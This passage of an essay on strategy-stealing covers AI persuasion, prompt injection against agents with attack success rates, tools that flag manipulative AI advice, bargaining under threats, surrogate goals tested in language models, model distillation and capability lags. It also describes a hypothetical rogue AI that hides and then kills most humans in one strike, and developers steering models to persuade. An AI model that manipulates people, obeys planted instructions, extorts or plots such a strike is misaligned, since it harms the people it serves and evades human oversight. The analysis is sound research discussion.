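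AI developers have a more definite advantage because they can control what their models argue for. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Three nearly always did, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in many others. A developer could use the same kind of control to make its models argue well for its own values and badly for everyone else's. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could go to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if all users had equal access. People who depend on those suppliers couldn't copy a developer's strategy without building their own models.

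### A rival with a fixed goal

Attackers can also manipulate a growth maximizer. If it is an AI whose only goal is growth, nobody can talk it into caring about happy lives. But it still has to read emails, websites and contracts that other people wrote, and attackers can hide instructions in them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this agent hijacking, and most researchers call it prompt injection.

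Every model in a large public test had this weakness. In the test, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Developers have since improved their defenses. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 tests with a web browser.

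Even a 2 per cent success rate for attacks could be too high for an AI that manages a fortune, since an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has admitted that developers may never fully solve the problem.

A planted instruction can make an AI transfer money to the wrong account, but the AI normally goes back to its old task once someone removes the instruction. This is more like tricking an employee than converting an owner. Some current models can hold a new position for longer. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether AI agents kept a new position on a controversial claim through eight unrelated interactions. With GPT and Mistral models, all the persuasion tactics made lasting changes more common. A Llama model changed its position most often when nobody used a tactic on it. But these models had no fixed goal to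 defend, so the result may not carry over to an AI that has one.

Both sides' AIs read untrusted text, so planted instructions threaten both, but the human-centered side also has a person whom a rival can persuade.

A human growth maximizer has both weaknesses too. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier for it to persuade in either direction. Political views, religiosity and age had no reliable connection with how easily it persuaded people. A tycoon who relies on AI for everything might therefore be easy to persuade.

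A tycoon who is sure of wanting only growth can easily guard against persuasion by ordering the AI to pursue growth forever and ignore any later change of mind. A human-centered owner could give a similar order, but would have to decide now what people will want for the rest of time. Christiano's version of strategy-stealing depends on leaving that decision until later, which also gives rivals more time to influence it.

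### Warnings, labels and AI advisers

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning that AI can have instructions to persuade and may select facts that support its case. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect on participants' political opinions by about 48 per cent. It didn't significantly lower their general trust in AI, and telling them which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

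*Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable loss of effect when people knew that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. But its uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a loss of about half, so the two results may not conflict, and they may not show that warnings weaken bad arguments while leaving good ones alone.

Warnings during a conversation can do more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that labeled manipulative replies, explained the tactics and pointed out what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less toward the AI's aim. But the explanations take effort to read, and in an early trial people found a detailed side panel overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

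Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a separate AI to watch for manipulation while people planned a trip and did research for a presentation. Without help, people followed 71.7 per cent of the recommendations the manipulative AI was steering them toward. Simple alerts at the right moment lowered this to 53.7 per cent. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each alert clearly helped. Across all groups, 80 per cent of participants never flagged any manipulative reply, so an owner can't count on noticing manipulation.

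These defenses take few resources, but an owner who still follows more than half of a manipulator's recommendations isn't safe. Tom Davidson proposed a more ambitious defense in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* (2023). One AI learns to deceive people in tests, a second analyzes how it succeeded, and a third uses the results to warn people. If a rival's AI later uses a trick that is new to people, that trick has probably already come up in training, but the third AI could miss one that hasn't. The tests might also reveal a few tricks that work unusually well on people, who could then learn to resist them. But somebody has to build a highly manipulative AI and let it practice on people.

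Christiano imagines automated systems reading most messages before he does and telling him what effect the sender intended. If a manipulator can predict that a message will make him do something for a reason he wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defender can predict it too. This applies strategy-stealing to persuasion, and it is a good answer as long as the defender is as capable as the attacker and knows as much about the owner.

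The defender must also judge which reasons the owner would endorse, and checking facts isn't enough for that. Even when Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts that gave a false impression. An adviser that screens out misleading selections has to decide what a fair picture would be. An adviser with bad judgment, or one that somebody has tampered with, can mislead the owner more easily than any rival could. An owner could compare advisers from different developers, but would have to pay for all of them and decide what to do when they disagree.

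The adviser may do better to answer arguments than to block them. The AI with no safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. Participants then learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. An owner who always hears the other side before acting would get much of this protection, if the adviser knows which claims are false.

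Waiting would also help, because most of the effect of a single conversation fades. An owner could require a year's delay before changing their long-term goals or making a very large gift, while the AI runs the business as usual. Such decisions are rare, so the delay would hardly slow the owner's growth. The delay would help less against a rival who can keep talking to the owner all year.

### Cutting off contact

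The most thorough defense against persuasion is isolation. Christiano thinks people would find this a bigger sacrifice than physical shelter. People in a shelter can still follow the news, argue with strangers and talk to friends outside. An isolated owner would have to give up most of that, since a rival could use any of it to persuade them. The owner would also miss the arguments they need to work out what they want.

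Isolating a few people for a short time is much easier. Trustees who control a large fund could spend a month out of contact before a major decision, as some juries do during a trial. But they would still hold the beliefs they had already picked up, and a democracy can't isolate all its voters.

An AI that pursues only growth could ignore every argument about its goals without growing any less. But it would still have to read prices, contracts and offers to trade, so it couldn't avoid all instructions planted in them.

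## A one per cent minority that threatens to destroy everything

A rival that can't persuade an owner may still be able to threaten them. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 per cent of agents hold values X and 1 per cent hold values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the X-agents agree to split it evenly.

Even if the X-agents could destroy the world too, making the same threat wouldn't help them, because an even split would cost them 49 points out of 100. If they demanded everything instead, they would risk 99 points to gain one, while the Y-agents risk one point to gain 49. Some other plan might do as well, but it is hard to see what it would be.

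### How the threat changes the bargain

John Nash, who used the strategy-stealing argument on Hex, also published a theory of bargaining in 1950. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. In Nash's solution, the two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over this point.

Say the world is worth 100 points, and failure would leave the majority with a points and the minority with b. The product is largest when each side gets what failure would have left it, plus half of what the deal saves. The minority therefore gets

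b + (100 − a − b) / 2

If both sides would keep what they have without a deal, a is 99 and b is 1. A deal then saves nothing, and the split stays at 99 to 1. If failing to agree would end the world, a and b are both zero, and the minority gets 50. More generally, a minority that can destroy a fraction f of everything, including its own property, gets 1 + 49f.

| Share of the world the minority can destroy | Majority's points if bargaining fails | Minority's points if bargaining fails | Minority's points in a deal |
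|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 89.1 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In 1953 Nash added an earlier stage, in which each side chooses what it will do if bargaining fails. The minority's share is 50 + (b − a)/2, where a and b are what the majority and the minority get if bargaining fails. Destroying everything would take 99 points from the majority and one from the minority, leaving both with nothing, so threatening it gets the minority an even split. The split stays even if the majority makes the same threat. To do better, the majority would have to threaten something the minority considers worse than the destruction of everything.

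Nash's theory does not require the disagreement point to match what the sides had before they met. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that a deal can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, yet leave one of them worse off than if they had never met.

The even split depends on equal bargaining power. A later version of Nash's solution gives each side a weight, and with weights of 99 and 1, the minority would get only one point even after its threat. But in Mohseni's model the weights stand for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit, and a small group can have these to the same degree as a large one. One could defend the 99 to 1 weights by dividing the majority into 99 groups of the minority's size, as in Taylor's proof, and giving every group an equal say, but the Y-agents can make the same demand of all 99 groups at once.

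The calculation also assumes that each side values every point equally. A human-centered majority might care much more about its first galaxies than its last. If four times as much territory were only twice as good for the majority, while the minority still valued every point equally, the threat to destroy everything would get the minority 67 points instead of 50. The majority would give up more because most of what it values would come from a small, secure share.

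### Whether the minority would carry out its threat

Once the majority has refused, the minority would lose its last point by destroying the world and gain nothing. A minority that cares only about Y would rather back down, and the majority knows this. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that both sides must carry out their threats.

Giving in can be better for the majority even if it isn't sure that the minority is serious. Refusing leaves it with 99 points if the minority is bluffing and nothing otherwise. Accepting 50 points is better once the chance of destruction is above 49/99, or about half. If the minority asks for only ten more points, a chance of about one in ten is enough. A minority that few people believe can therefore still gain by demanding less.

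The minority has little to lose by making the threat. Even if it always carried out the threat after a refusal, demanding an even split would leave it better off on average if the majority had more than a one in fifty chance of giving in.

Reputation can make some threats believable. A blackmailer with many targets may ruin one of them so that the next will pay. Destroying the world can't build a useful reputation, since there would be no one left to threaten. Reputation is more useful to the target, who can become known for refusing smaller threats.

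AI may offer a more reliable way to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, suggests that an AI could hand a negotiation to another AI whose binding instructions everyone can inspect. The outcome then depends largely on who commits first. If the majority visibly binds itself to refuse before the minority has made its threat, the minority gains nothing by threatening. But if the minority binds itself first, the majority must either accept half of the world or lose all of it.

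Both sides might also commit before either sees what the other has done. The center imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, when neither can check on the other until after a delay. In Christiano's example, a similar delay could end the world even though both sides would have preferred almost any deal.

### Threatening what only the target values

The Y-agents lose their own property if they destroy the world, but they would lose much less by harming something that only the X-agents care about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses such threats. In its example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources.

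Suppose that the Y-agents can spend a tenth of a point on something that is as bad for the X-agents as losing 20 points. If bargaining failed, the X-agents would be left with the equivalent of 79 points and the Y-agents with 0.9, so Nash's solution gives the Y-agents about 11 points. To gain that much by threatening only to destroy resources, the Y-agents would have to be able to destroy a fifth of the world.

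There is also no obvious limit to how bad such harm can be. For an AI that wants paperclips, the worst outcome is having none, but an owner who cares about suffering may think some outcomes much worse than an empty universe. If the threatened outcome is as bad for the majority as owning everything would be good, Nash's solution gives the minority the whole world.

Rivals can gain by threatening owners who care about fragile things, such as human bodies, which a plague can harm without damaging any machines. Even if the owner's AI is as capable as the rival's, it has no equivalent threat to make against a rival that values nothing fragile.

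In his essay, MacAskill is mostly hopeful about bargaining, because groups with different values can often trade to mutual advantage. Threats could undo much of this benefit even if people seldom carry them out. Suppose that 98 per cent of resources go to good uses and 2 per cent to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 49 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the harm cancels out all the good. On some moral views bad things count for more than good ones, and terrible outcomes may also take fewer resources to produce than wonderful ones.

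The essay sorts moral views by features such as whether value keeps growing with resources or levels off. If people devote even a small but meaningful share of resources to carrying out threats, a mostly great future seems likely on only one type of view, in which value levels off, good and bad are combined into a single total, and bad doesn't weigh much more heavily than good.

MacAskill and his co-author conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented these threats, or that it would last. They admit that they haven't studied threats closely. Little public research on threats exists, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

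### Refusing every threat

The simplest defense is to commit never to give in. If the Y-agents know that the X-agents will refuse whatever happens, they can only lose their own point by threatening. Refusing also discourages other groups from making the same threat. If four groups of 1 per cent could each destroy the world, and all five parties had equal bargaining power, Nash's solution would leave the majority with only 20 points.

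For this to work, the majority has to commit first, and the minority has to notice and believe it. The minority may find it hard to believe that people who love their children would accept destruction rather than give in. The majority also needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargaining. A supplier who says deliveries will stop unless the price rises could be making a threat or an offer, and a buyer who treats every such statement as a threat will miss many good trades.

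Tobias Baumann raises a further objection in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish anyone who adopts one. The punishment would fall on whatever the target cares about most. Baumann doesn't think this rules out refusal, but he suggests adopting a less provocative defense first, so that any punishment does less damage.

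### Giving threats a harmless target

The less provocative defense is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an owner gives an AI so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it and coined the name in 2017.

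In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her goals so that she also desperately wants to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice gives in as often as before, but when she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

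In Christiano's example, the X-agents could make their AI treat the Y-agents burning their own 1 per cent as being just as bad as the end of the world. The Y-agents would lose one point by carrying out either threat. If bargaining failed, they would burn their own property and the X-agents would still have 99 points.

Baumann sets several conditions:

- The new goal mustn't interfere with ordinary life. Platinum spheres of that size are rare enough, or the AI could care about them only when somebody makes a threat.
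- Rivals mustn't be able to threaten both goals with one action. "Prevent murder" would be a useless surrogate for Alice's survival.
- Rivals must believe that the AI really has the new goal.
- Threatening the new goal must be about as attractive as threatening the old one. If it is less attractive, rivals will ignore it, and if it is more attractive, they will make more threats.

The last condition is hard to meet because the price of platinum may change, or a particular rival may have plenty of it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as a main obstacle, since each side may not know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

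Convincing Bob is just as difficult. Once he has switched to threatening the sphere, Alice would be better off not caring about it, so he needs evidence that she hasn't secretly stopped. He might get it by inspecting or simulating an AI, but he can't do the same with a human mind.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios with two versions of each threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the other, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often in both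 versions.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other approaches worked much better, one of which was to train the model on examples in which it answered the harmless threat as it would have answered the real one.

The other approach divided the task into three prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then answered the rewritten scenario without seeing the original. Separating the prompts matters because a model that knows that nothing real is at stake might be less willing to give in. As a fourth method, the researchers trained the model to do the rewriting step.

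They also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as an art project or a bush fire. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Training changed them by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5 per cent if the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 per cent if it couldn't.

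The researchers had to adjust the task to get a useful test. Some models tended not to give in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to imitate. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones.

The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The only choice tested was whether to give in to a threat, since no rival decided which threat to make. The results therefore show that an AI can be taught to react as the plan requires, which was far from obvious, but they leave open whether a real threatener would make the kind of threat the plan is designed to attract.

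### Agreeing to make conflict less costly

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or send only its leader. If both demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war.

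Without an agreement, both commissions would raise armies, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The parliaments could instead give the commissions new instructions that apply only if both countries adopt them. Under these instructions, neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same rewards and the same fear of a clash. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without them, and nobody dies.

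The parliaments assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The parliaments don't have to predict what the commissions will choose, or agree on what would be fair.

But each country must believe that the other's commission really fears a harmless clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes agreements that outsiders can check by watching what the countries do. In its example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim it with its navy or by diplomatic announcement. Under the agreement, they write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then act according to a rule they fixed in advance.

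| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both choose the navy | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

If both write "navy", the rule requires them to draw lots, with an even chance of war or of sharing the seaway, so war is no longer certain. Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so neither country has a new reason to be more or less aggressive. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the case where both choose the navy, based on a five in eight chance of war, but their formula gives −4.) A court could enforce such a contract, or a country that broke it could lose its reputation. Neither the court nor the risk to their reputation would restrain the Y-agents if they really meant to destroy the world.

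The parties must also choose among several possible agreements. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looked for such agreements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made these agreements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing one harder, because the players could then argue over how to divide the benefits.

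*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) presents another method, renegotiation. Each side's program makes its usual demands, and if these clash, the programs switch to a result that is better for both. In the version the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, neither side does worse than if it had fully conceded. If the X-agents demand 99 points and the Y-agents demand 50, a clash would leave the X-agents with at least 50 and the Y-agents with at least 1.

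This safety net tempts both sides to demand more. The X-agents could now refuse every demand for an even split at no risk, and the Y-agents could threaten just as freely. Each side will want proof that the other isn't demanding more because of the agreement. To provide it, a side would have to show what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. AIs that can read each other's code may be able to do this, but it is very hard for people.

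### Whether capable agents would let it come to that

Many people expect highly capable agents to avoid carrying out destructive threats, because both sides could do better by making the same deal without the destruction. Christiano and Greenblatt are fairly optimistic about bargaining. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing such conflicts, thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default.

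The center still worries that people or early AIs will rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible safeguard against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

Intelligence may also not be enough to prevent incompatible demands. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different beliefs, or reason differently when their computing power is limited. Each could then reasonably expect the other to give way. Reading each other's code might help them avoid incompatible demands, but it also makes it easier to issue binding threats.

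Capable agents would probably seldom destroy much, as the optimists argue, because both sides lose by it and have several ways to avoid it. But the minority benefits most from its threat when it doesn't have to carry it out. In Nash's solution, the Y-agents get their 49 extra points without damaging anything. MacAskill's essay makes the same point about people with good values, who may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

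Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements don't solve this problem. The center's main examples leave bargaining power unchanged, which it considers an advantage because higher demands could make conflict more likely and lower demands could make a party easier to exploit. Baumann acknowledges that a surrogate goal doesn't stop a malicious agent from gaining resources and power through extortion. If the X-agents' AI gives in to harmless threats as often as it would to real ones, the Y-agents gain just as much from extortion.

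To keep its 99 per cent, the majority has to convince the minority that it won't give in to threats, or limit how much the minority can destroy. Its greater resources help most with limiting the destruction. A minority that could destroy only 2 per cent of the world would gain about one percentage point under Nash's solution, instead of 49.

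## Chinese developers copying American AI models, and what cannot be copied

The majority had far more to lose, so it couldn't usefully copy the threat to destroy everything. AI developers copy one another all the time. Their main technique is *distillation*, in which they put questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keep the useful answers, and train a cheaper "student" model on them.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, so its developers need neither the teacher's code nor its makers' plans. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The project is one of many in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne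 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student still needs advanced chips.

### How much of the catching up is copying

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. US officials had raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

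Distillation is legal, and American companies use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so the complaint is largely about how Chinese companies got those outputs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations of about 49,000 fraudulent accounts and at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million of these exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and more than 13 million to MiniMax, but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

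A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also thinks Washington exaggerates the importance of distillation. DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough in January 2025 came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot worked out for itself how to run swarms of AI agents. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

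The timing partly supports this view. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Anthropic dates the Alibaba campaign, the largest it has reported, to April through June 2026, which is too late to explain the narrowing. Earlier copying of other American models might explain some of it. SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone can't separate the effect of distillation from Chinese developers' own progress.

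Prominent American developers now also build products on top of Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

Distillation can bring a developer close to the leader, but a model trained only on another model's answers will rarely surpass it. To take the lead, the developer also has to do its own research. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation could end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

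### What a lag of a few months is worth

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the lag between proprietary models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. As of December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind at its release in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

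Other estimates are somewhat longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month lag, citing Mozilla. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months. Followers may be further behind than these figures suggest, because leading companies also have unreleased models.

How much a lag matters depends on the pace of progress. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

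2^(L/3.6)

| Follower | Lag in months | Leader's horizon is longer by | The same, if progress were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 3.1 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla) | 4 | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.8 | 3.1 times | 9.4 times |
| Open-weight models on cybersecurity | 7 | 3.8 times | 14.8 times |

If the leader can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, a model seven months behind can complete tasks that take a person about seven hours. The table assumes that each lag, in months, is the same on long tasks as on the tests used to measure it, which may not be true.

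*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the table depends only on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time would put the factor for seven months between 3.4 and 4.5.

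A follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability when progress accelerates. If the pace doubles, the factor by which it trails is squared. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

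METR based this finding on confidential information from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Followers can still copy the results of a secret method by distilling the resulting model, but only once the leader sells access to it.

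### When a constant lag decides the contest

A follower with a constant lag need not keep falling further behind as a share of the leader's wealth. If both sides' wealth grows at the same steady rate, a seven-month delay leaves the follower poorer by a constant proportion. If progress eventually levels off, the follower catches up seven months after the leader reaches the ceiling.

The seven-month lag decides the contest if the leader can take something in that time and keep it. It may also decide the contest if progress speeds up as better AI does more of the research on the next AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, though a shortage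 is still possible.

A careful leader may want to use its lead to work on safety. The forum writers tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and stolen secrets.

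If a follower working alone would advance at half the leader's usual pace, a leader six months ahead could stop for a year before the follower caught up. A follower that depended entirely on copying would have nothing new to copy once it matched the leader's last public model. The more a follower relies on distillation, the longer a careful leader can pause without losing its lead.

The two writers think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable, since any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A leading developer could release its best models late or to fewer customers, but it would lose income.

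### Assets that a latecomer can't reproduce

Followers can copy a model because using a set of answers doesn't use them up. Most other advantages are harder to reproduce.

| Asset | How a latecomer can get an equivalent |
|---|---|
| Published methods | Read them |
| Trained models | Download open-weight models; distill the others in part |
| Chips | Buy them, if anyone will sell |
| Chip factories | Spend years and a great deal of money building them |
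| Energy sites | Use a worse site or a different source of power |
| Land and orbits | Buy from the holder or take what is left |
| Legal privileges | Persuade the state to grant another or to end the first |
| Positions in institutions | Wait for a vacancy or change the rules |

In the first few rows, a latecomer loses time or money but can still catch up. But a latecomer who needs a particular orbit or a seat on a court may have to wait until the current holder gives it up.

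Strategy-stealing can work with a substitute asset. An owner who misses the best river for a hydroelectric dam can build solar panels instead, and may end up only slightly poorer. The latecomer loses the difference in value between the best asset and the best substitute, as with the Norwegian fund's excluded shares. Some positions in institutions, however, have no substitute.

Christiano's parliament with obscure rules is an example. Suppose three members choose among proposals A, B and C.

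| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

If each member votes for the proposal they prefer in each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, always by two votes to one. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes. A chair who wants A can begin with B against C. B wins, then loses to A. A chair who wants C can begin with A against B.

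Each member has one vote, but only the chair can use this maneuver, and the other two have no equivalent. They could have insisted earlier on choosing the chair by lot, which would have given each member an equal chance of becoming chair. Such a reform works best before anyone knows who will benefit from the old rules.

### When an asset gives bargaining power

Even an indispensable input may give its owner little power. Mohseni proves in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, because the groups undercut one another. This holds no matter how much the AI needs the input.

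The same reasoning applies to rival owners. Suppose a developer needs chips that cost $1 billion to make and are worth $10 billion to it. A single seller can bargain for a large part of the $9 billion difference. If two sellers offer identical chips and compete on price, the price falls to about $1 billion and the developer gets nearly all of the difference.

Answers from leading AI models are closer to the second case. A Chinese developer that loses access to Claude can turn to OpenAI's models, or may regain access to Claude through what SCSP calls a transfer station, an intermediary that hides who is asking. Anthropic therefore can't gain much bargaining power by refusing access on its own, unlike ASML, which is the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

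Sellers can create such a chokepoint by acting together, and governments can make them do so. In November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. But the power then belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, not the whole country. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares about nobody, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs people. Unless the group shares its gains, everyone else starts to depend much sooner on the AI caring about them.

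### Striking first

A successful first strike is the clearest example of a move that only one side can make. In a forum discussion of Christiano's assumption, one participant imagined a rogue AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources. It would hide from the humans who controlled the rest, then kill almost all of them in a single attack that nobody could block. The humans could match this plan by destroying the AI first with overwhelming force, but they wouldn't know they had an enemy.

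Another participant replied that the humans need only an equally good plan, not a copy. The first participant accepted this but thought it missed the point. The 99 to 1 example assumes either a failure of secrecy or a very different balance between attack and defense, and any discussion of it should say so at the start.

The objection holds once the weapon is ready, but the reply is stronger for the period before that, when all 99 human groups could have searched for the same weapon. If everyone searches equally hard and has the same chance of success, the rival finds it first 1 per cent of the time. That rises to about 9 per cent if each human group puts in a tenth of the rival's effort, and to 100 per cent if no human group searches.

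Finding the weapon first helps only if the finder acts on it. A growth maximizer might use it, but a human-centered owner who refuses to kill would have to prevent others from building one, perhaps by inspecting laboratories and large computing sites. A majority can do this much more easily than a minority can, but it has to start before any enemy is visible.

Defenders can also try to survive an attack by spreading out across many sites. If a strike has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each site, it has a 35 per cent chance of destroying all of them when there are ten, and about a 0.5 per cent chance when there are fifty. An owner can protect factories and backup data this way, and the surviving sites could retaliate. But an owner who cares about people gains much less if only one city in fifty survives. Spreading out would also help very little against a plague or a flaw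 in shared software, which might reach every site at once.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not need to attack anyone if its economy could grow until every other economy was negligible. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and leaves aside military intervention.

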